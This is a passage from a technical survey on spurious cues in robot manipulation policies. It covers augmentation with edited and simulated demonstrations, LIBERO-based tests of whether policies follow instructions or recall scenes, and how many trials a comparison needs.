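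A test on a real robot varied only the objects' colour. All 100 original recordings showed black objects, and the researchers added seven recoloured copies of each recording. Training with the copies raised success on objects in new colours from 0 of 40 trials to 19 of 40, while success on black objects stayed about the same (21 and 23 of 40). Colour never varied in the original recordings, so its mutual information with the task was zero, yet the policy trained on them failed whenever the colour changed. Low mutual information is therefore reassuring only for factors that vary in the data.

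A second robot had learned from 43 recordings of a red cube, and the researchers added a copy of each with a blue cube and a matching instruction. When they put both cubes on the table and asked for the blue one, the robot succeeded in 9 of 21 trials, up from 0 of 21 without the added copies. Success may have stayed below half because each training picture showed only one cube, so the policy never had to use the colour word to choose between two.

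About a fifth of the edited descriptions were no different from the originals, and these cases stayed in the data. Outlines of objects and grippers can also shift in the generated video, which could make the recorded action slightly wrong. The instruction is based on the edited description rather than the finished video, so it may not match what the video shows.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, edited the first frame of each recording and used a video generator to carry the new look through the rest. They tested several changes separately on a real robot, with 20 trials each. These are the results for π0 picking up a toy:

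| Test scene | Real recordings only | With edited recordings | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| New lighting | 35% | 70% | 35 |
| New stray objects | 30% | 65% | 35 |
| New background | 5% | 85% | 80 |
| New table texture | 5% | 85% | 80 |

Success also rose by 30 points in the original scene, so most of the gain for lighting and stray objects could be general improvement. The gains for background and table texture are much too large for that explanation. The original policy had almost always failed under those two changes.

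Editing a video can't easily change where objects are, because the robot would then need to move differently. *CRAFT* (2026), which is unrelated to the training method of the same name, first adapts the recorded movement in a simulator, for example to a new object position. It then extracts outlines from the simulation, and a video generator turns them into realistic video.

### Cues that the simulator adds

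Like edited photographs, synthetic robot data can introduce its own spurious cues. Tong and colleagues warn of artifacts and implausible motion in generated video. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. MolmoBot's pretrained vision network was kept fixed to reduce this risk, so that training could not adapt it to simulation artifacts.

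When a training set mixes real and simulated demonstrations, the look of the images reveals whether each demonstration is real or simulated. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, using a robot that pushes a T-shaped block into place. Adding simulated demonstrations to 50 real ones raised success from 10 of 20 trials to as many as 19. The researchers then trained small classifiers to tell real from simulated scenes using the policies' internal values. The classifiers were 100% accurate on values from the image-processing stage and 74% to 93% accurate on values from the last layer.

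The policies had kept this information because the simulated block moved differently from the real one, so the best push was different too. To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator, which let them remove the differences one at a time. Making the two simulators look identical raised success when their physics matched and lowered it when their physics differed. In the latter case, giving the policy the simulator's identity restored success.

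Whether the simulator's appearance is a spurious cue depends on the physics. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) found that when two simulators looked similar but had different physics, policies that represented them more similarly could do worse. Builders who mix real and simulated demonstrations should match the physics as closely as they can and label each demonstration as real or simulated.

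In RoboTwin 2.0, adding randomized simulated demonstrations to real ones greatly improved success on cluttered real tables, even though the real demonstrations all showed clear tables. A policy that can tell simulation from reality might learn to ignore clutter only in simulation, but that doesn't seem to have happened here.

### How much variation to use

Too much variation in training can make a policy worse at its ordinary task. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges of randomized physical properties for a walking robot. The error in the robot's forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained on widely varying conditions may learn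 cautious movements that are safe in all of them. A policy trained on unrealistic combinations of settings can also learn to ignore things that matter.

Training a robot on variation it will never encounter may be wasted effort. *AffordSim* (2026) tested whether a robot could put a banana on a plate, with the banana always starting within a 10 cm area. The π0.5 model's success rate rose from 30% to 50% when the range of starting positions in training widened from 10 cm to 20 cm, but fell to 40% when the range widened to 30 cm, despite more than twice as many demonstrations. Each result comes from only ten trials, so the drop represents one more failure, but the extra 1,500 demonstrations brought no visible benefit.

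The right share of edited recordings is also uncertain. Tong and colleagues measured how far a policy's predicted movements were from the recorded ones. In new scenes, the error was 0.070 with real recordings only and 0.001 with one or two edited recordings for each real one. It jumped to 0.024 with three, which they interpret as a point where training becomes unstable. But it fell to about 0.002 with four or five, so the jump may reflect an unlucky training run. In familiar scenes, the error rose from 0.0021 with no edited recordings to 0.0048 with five per real one, so a builder choosing a ratio should test the policy in familiar scenes as well as new ones.

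## Testing whether a robot policy follows the task or the scene

A robot that puts a bowl on a plate when told to may be following the instruction, or it may have recognized the scene and repeated the movement that went with it in the training recordings. Both put the bowl on the plate, so ordinary successes can't distinguish them. A test has to change either the instruction or the scene so that following the instruction and repeating the recorded movement would lead to different movements.

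Most of these tests build on LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm tasks in which Xing and colleagues swapped camera angles. LIBERO is the most widely used benchmark of its kind. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers that reported results on it in March 2026 alone.

### What a LIBERO score measures

LIBERO has 40 tasks in four suites of ten, which *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes as follows:

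- Spatial varies the layout and keeps the objects the same.
- Object varies the objects and keeps the layout the same.
- Goal keeps both the same and varies what the robot has to do.
- Long varies all three, in tasks with several steps.

A policy usually trains on demonstrations of these tasks and then attempts each one 50 times. *Beyond Which* (2026) reports that OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model from 2024, succeeded in 76.5% of trials. Its 2025 successor, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1%, and π0.5 in 96.9%.

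These scores are less impressive than they look because the test closely resembles the training data. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that both use the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and conditions for success. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little to notice. A policy that had memorized one movement per scene could do well on much of the test.

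### Removing the instruction

The simplest check is to give the policy its camera images and no instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, did this with three policies:

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
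| π0.5 | Yes | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| π0.5 | No | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |
| π0 | Yes | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| π0 | No | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |

The results depend on how well the scene identifies the task. All ten Goal tasks take place in one scene, so a policy without an instruction can only guess which to do, and one that always did the same task would score 10%. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains that each target in the Object suite comes with its own set of other objects. The combination of groceries on the table therefore identifies the task, and OpenVLA-OFT did as well there without an instruction as with one.

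In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test and found a significant drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% that Fang and colleagues found on Goal. But the 10% is probably right, because *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also reports 10% on Goal for a version of the policy that was trained on all four suites and given unreadable instructions.

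This test shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a policy uses it when given an instruction. Blind baselines in question answering have the same limit. A low score doesn't prove that a policy follows instructions well, because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input and may disrupt the policy. π0 did worst without instructions, but a later test showed that it uses them mainly to recall where an object used to be.

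### Changing the instruction and keeping the scene

A stricter test asks for something new in a familiar scene. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual") by writing new, feasible instructions for LIBERO's scenes. It has four suites:

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks with objects that were only part of the background in training.
- CF-Object has 10 tasks that ask for a different object.
- CF-Long has 10 tasks with several steps and new targets.
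- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that the policy never saw when it trained on LIBERO.

A robot may go for the right object and then drop it, so the researchers measured a grounding rate as well as success. This is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the requested object, whether or not the robot completes the task. They also counted how often the robot did the scene's original task instead:

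| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column is the best evidence of a shortcut. The policies usually performed the wrong task competently, whereas difficulty with the new tasks alone would have caused many kinds of failure.

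The researchers removed the familiar object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions to check whether the object had been drawing the robot away. The average grounding rate of the three policies rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and their average success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. For π0.5, success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The policies could therefore already do many of the tasks they had failed, though part of the gain may have come simply from having a less cluttered table.

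Fang and colleagues also tried a remedy that leaves the policy's training alone. At each step it computes one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

movement = without instruction + ω × (with instruction − without instruction)

A value of ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence. This raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to only 16.8%, or to only 21.7% when a separately trained image-only policy supplied the movement without an instruction.

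### Recalling a place instead of finding the object

A policy can respond to the instruction without looking for the object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they requested a different object in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to where the scene's original task had always begun, which the researchers call a scene shortcut. π0 and a variant of it went to where the requested object had been in training, although something else was now there, and π0.5 usually did the same. This is an instruction shortcut, in which the policy uses the words to recall a location from training.

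Moving an object while keeping the instruction shows whether a policy can find the object, but it can't separate the two shortcuts, because both lead to the object's old place. Five of the six policies almost never found the moved object. π0.5 reached it in 42 of 200 trials, or in 29 by a stricter count that excludes trials where the object was moved to another task's usual place.

Zhang and colleagues then examined π0.5's internals to find out why it so often failed. The instruction can affect the movement by two routes. The network can use the object's name to find the object in the image and then plan a movement from the image, or it can plan the movement directly from the words. With neither route blocked, the robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the direct route raised this to 64, and blocking the route through the image lowered it to 0. In the original scenes,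 the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with or without the direct route blocked. The conflict between the routes therefore does not show up in ordinary LIBERO trials, where both lead to the same spot.

π0.5 generates a movement by adjusting random numbers in small steps. Zhang and colleagues measured how each route changes the adjustment v, then replaced v with

v + 5 × (effect of the image route) − (effect of the direct route)

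This raised success on moved objects in the Object suite from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. It did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which the network already had trouble locating by name, so two robots that reach for the same wrong place may need different fixes.

### Perturbing the scene

LIBERO-Plus, by Fei and colleagues, changes seven things about LIBERO's scenes and instructions, mostly without changing the task, in 10,030 test cases. The table shows results from the researchers' initial experiments for OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and UniVLA, another vision-language-action model:

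| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Position of the outside camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

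Not every drop in the table comes from a spurious cue. A new starting pose requires a different movement, so a policy may fail because it never learned that movement. Moving the camera leaves the correct movement unchanged, so those failures are better evidence that the policy relies on a spurious cue. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, whose view stays useful when the outside camera moves. A version without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time.

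A small drop in success can also be misleading, because rewording an instruction does little harm to a policy that ignores it. OpenVLA-OFT coped well with reworded instructions, but when Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to request a different object in the scene, its success fell almost to zero and it tended to carry out the original task.

Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, and success was consistently lower than it would be if the two changes acted independently. For example, two independent changes that each cut success from 100% to 80% would together leave 64%.

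Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 recordings with changed conditions. Training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them raised its overall success on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated process produced the training and test variations, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of change.

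LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance and positions, the surroundings, and the instruction, which is either paraphrased or replaced with one for a new task. Zhou and colleagues found that policies with over 90% success on LIBERO fell to 0% under some of these changes, mostly new positions and new tasks. In separate demonstrations, a robot told to pick up the salad dressing reached for where the bottle usually stood, even after the researchers had removed it. The robot also picked up the bottle when the instruction was a string of random letters.

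LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5, which had learned LIBERO from demonstrations, with an open reasoning model they had trained in simulation by rewarding success. Their model takes camera images as input, reasons in words and then chooses the gripper's next position.

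| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, average | 53.3% | 62.1% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

π0.5 kept its lead when the changes were mainly to appearance and lost it when the robot had to move differently. The reasoning model trained on the same scenes and tasks, so data in which the scene reveals the task doesn't always produce a policy that depends on the scene. The comparison can't show what protected it, because the two policies differ in their starting model and training method as well as in whether they reason. Reasoning does seem to matter for success in general, since the model's score on ordinary LIBERO fell to 21.9% when it reasoned only briefly.

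The 0.75% is uncertain. Tang and colleagues took it from published results, while Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 on the same kind of test and measured 29.6%. Zhang's team left out the Long suite, but that can't explain the difference, because a policy that averages 0.75% over four suites can average at most 1% over any three of them. The teams may have used different versions of the policy or the test. Even 29.6% is far below the reasoning model's 57.4%.

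*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark that separates three kinds of test case: those like the training data, new combinations of familiar elements, and new domains. π0.5 did best of the policies tested, scoring 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations. Experiments on the benchmark also support collecting training data in the Stair pattern that Gao and colleagues tested.

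### Graded levels of difficulty

LIBERO-X, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-X*, adds changes one on top of another in five levels. It also has its own training set of 2,520 demonstrations, which people recorded by controlling the simulated arm in virtual reality. Each scene has six tasks on average, compared with 2.6 in LIBERO, so the scene gives away less about the task. The researchers trained five policies on this set and tested them at every level:

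| Level | What it adds | π0.5 | Average of five policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 65.2% | 39.4% |
| 2 | Larger shifts in position | 53.2% | 29.6% |
| 3 | Objects swapped, irrelevant objects added | 36.0% | 17.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and objects | 24.1% | 11.5% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% | 8.2% |

The levels are cumulative, so each new change can only reduce the success rate left after the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues call the loss from rewording modest, at about 3 points, but it is more than a quarter of the success rate left after level 4. The average falls most at level 3, where objects change places, both in points and as a share of the rate at the previous level.

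Even level 1 of LIBERO-X is hard, although its scenes closely resemble the training data. The policies had only about four demonstrations per task, and the time limit was 10% longer than people needed on average. A low score therefore doesn't by itself indicate that a policy relies on a spurious cue. The drop in score from one level to the next is more informative.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus data. It scored 0.9% at level 1, while the version trained on LIBERO-X's much smaller set scored 29.0%. They credit the greater variety of movements in their data, since LIBERO-Plus reuses LIBERO's recorded movements under new conditions. That may be right, but the comparison is uneven because only the LIBERO-X version had trained on tasks and scenes very similar to the test. The result does show that variation in appearance didn't prepare the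 policy for these new tasks.

### Auditing the benchmark itself

Jiang and colleagues asked how little ability a policy needs to score well. They built a probe with about 0.09 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. It has a pretrained image network but no language encoder, and it was not trained on other robot data. It receives the task's number instead of an instruction.

| LIBERO suite | Probe, best checkpoint | Probe, final checkpoint | Best published policy |
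| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 99.0% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 94.8% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 88.0% | 98.8% |

The best-checkpoint scores somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers saved several versions during training and chose the one that did best on the test. LIBERO's rules allow this because it has no separate validation set.

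The probe is given the task's identity, so it does well on Goal, where policies without an instruction score about 10%. Its results show that a policy can succeed on LIBERO without understanding language, as long as something tells it which of the known tasks to do. Tang and colleagues measured a lower score, 80.6%, for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that they used without further training. If the probe can beat GPT-6 Astra, a high score on LIBERO is evidently a poor measure of general ability.

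The probe did much worse on two benchmarks with more varied scenes. On the randomized version of RoboTwin 2.0 it scored 59.4%, compared with 96.1% for the best published policy. On RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, it scored 18.8%, compared with 79.2%.

Jiang and colleagues mainly object that the changes in LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO take the policy outside its training distribution, so a drop in success might show weak generalization rather than overfitting to the benchmark. To isolate overfitting, they changed only things that had already varied in training.

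Jiang and colleagues tested this with CALVIN, in which a robot at a table gets five instructions in a row. In the training data, coloured blocks start anywhere within a certain range, but the standard test always puts them in the same few places. When the researchers drew new positions from the training range, the X-VLA policy completed an average of 3.14 tasks out of five, down from 4.17. It completed all five in 45.9% of runs, down from 70.9%. Two older policies fell from 3.24 to 2.50 tasks and from 2.37 to 1.87. Jiang and colleagues note that later policies lost more, but the proportional losses were similar, at 21% to 25%.

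Results were similar in SimplerEnv, the simulated copy of real robot setups that Xing and colleagues call SIMPLER. X-VLA's success at stacking blocks fell from 59.7% to 31.3% when the blocks started on top of other blocks, even though its training recordings include this arrangement. The test's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so policies may have learned to act as if every block is on the table.

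Jiang and colleagues tested three policies on LIBERO using new starting positions drawn from the generator that made the official ones. Each policy's success rate changed by less than a percentage point, so the policies had not memorized the exact test cases. LIBERO's weakness is that all its cases fall within a narrow range.

Weak generalization is as much of a problem as overfitting for someone who wants a robot to follow new instructions, but the distinction matters more to someone deciding what data to collect. How the robot fails can help tell them apart. If it goes to the old object or the old place, as in the experiments by Fang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, that suggests a shortcut even when the test case lies outside the training distribution.

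Jiang and colleagues caution that when a probe succeeds by a shortcut, as theirs does, this proves that the benchmark allows the shortcut, not that other high-scoring policies use it. They compare this to a written driving test, which someone could pass by memorizing the answers even though many who pass can drive. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about shortcut studies in general.

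### How many trials a comparison needs

When many policies score above 95%, small gains are hard to tell from luck. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 490 of 500 trials and a new one succeeds in 495 of the same 500. Whether this is a real improvement depends on how many individual outcomes changed. The usual test calculates roughly

Z = (outcomes that improved − outcomes that got worse) / √(all outcomes that changed)

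and counts a gain as significant at the 5% level if Z is above 1.645. If the new policy fails only in five of the ten trials that defeated the old one, five outcomes improved and none got worse, so Z is about 2.2. If the two policies fail in completely different trials, ten outcomes improved and five got worse, and Z is about 1.3. A reader who knows only the averages, 98% and 99%, can't tell these cases apart.

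Jiang and colleagues worked out which claimed records would be significant under every possible pattern of individual outcomes. Only 19.8% met this standard on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other LIBERO records would be significant under some patterns but not others, so missing the standard doesn't mean they were luck. But with 50 trials per task, a gain of only one or two successes is never significant.

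Repeating a trial doesn't always give the same outcome. Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on two computers with different processors, using the same starting states and random seed. Tiny numerical differences appeared in all ten LIBERO tasks they tested. In five tasks, the differences grew until the robot moved differently, and sometimes one run succeeded while the other failed.

Real robots are slower to test, so evaluations use fewer trials and their results are less certain. According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 83%. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that when the true rate is near 50%, ten trials of one task give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 trials reduce it to about 10.

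Better test designs can provide more information per trial. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested 14 policies on the same 8,000 pairs of cases, in which one case had a change to the scene and the other didn't, and corrected for the number of comparisons. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) proposes using more detailed scores than success or failure, and checking results as they come in so that testing can stop once the evidence is clear.

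### A protocol for judging a claim of robustness

Someone who wants to check whether a policy is robust could proceed like this:

1. Write down which changes the claim covers. Success under new lighting is no evidence about moved objects or new instructions.
2. Run the policy without an instruction. If it still succeeds often, the scenes reveal the tasks, and the ordinary score can't show that the policy follows instructions.
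3. Ask for a different task in a familiar scene, leaving the usual object in place. Record what the robot touches first and how often it completes the old task.
4. Remove the usual object and repeat the same instruction. A large rise in success suggests that the robot already had the skill and the familiar object was misleading it.
5. Move the requested object and put another in its old place, to find out whether the policy looks for the object or remembers a location.
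6. Report changes within the training range separately from changes outside it, and test some changes in combination.
7. If the policy trained on varied data, include at least one kind of variation that was absent from training.
8. Choose the number of trials in advance, give every policy the same starting states, and publish the outcome of each trial along with the average.
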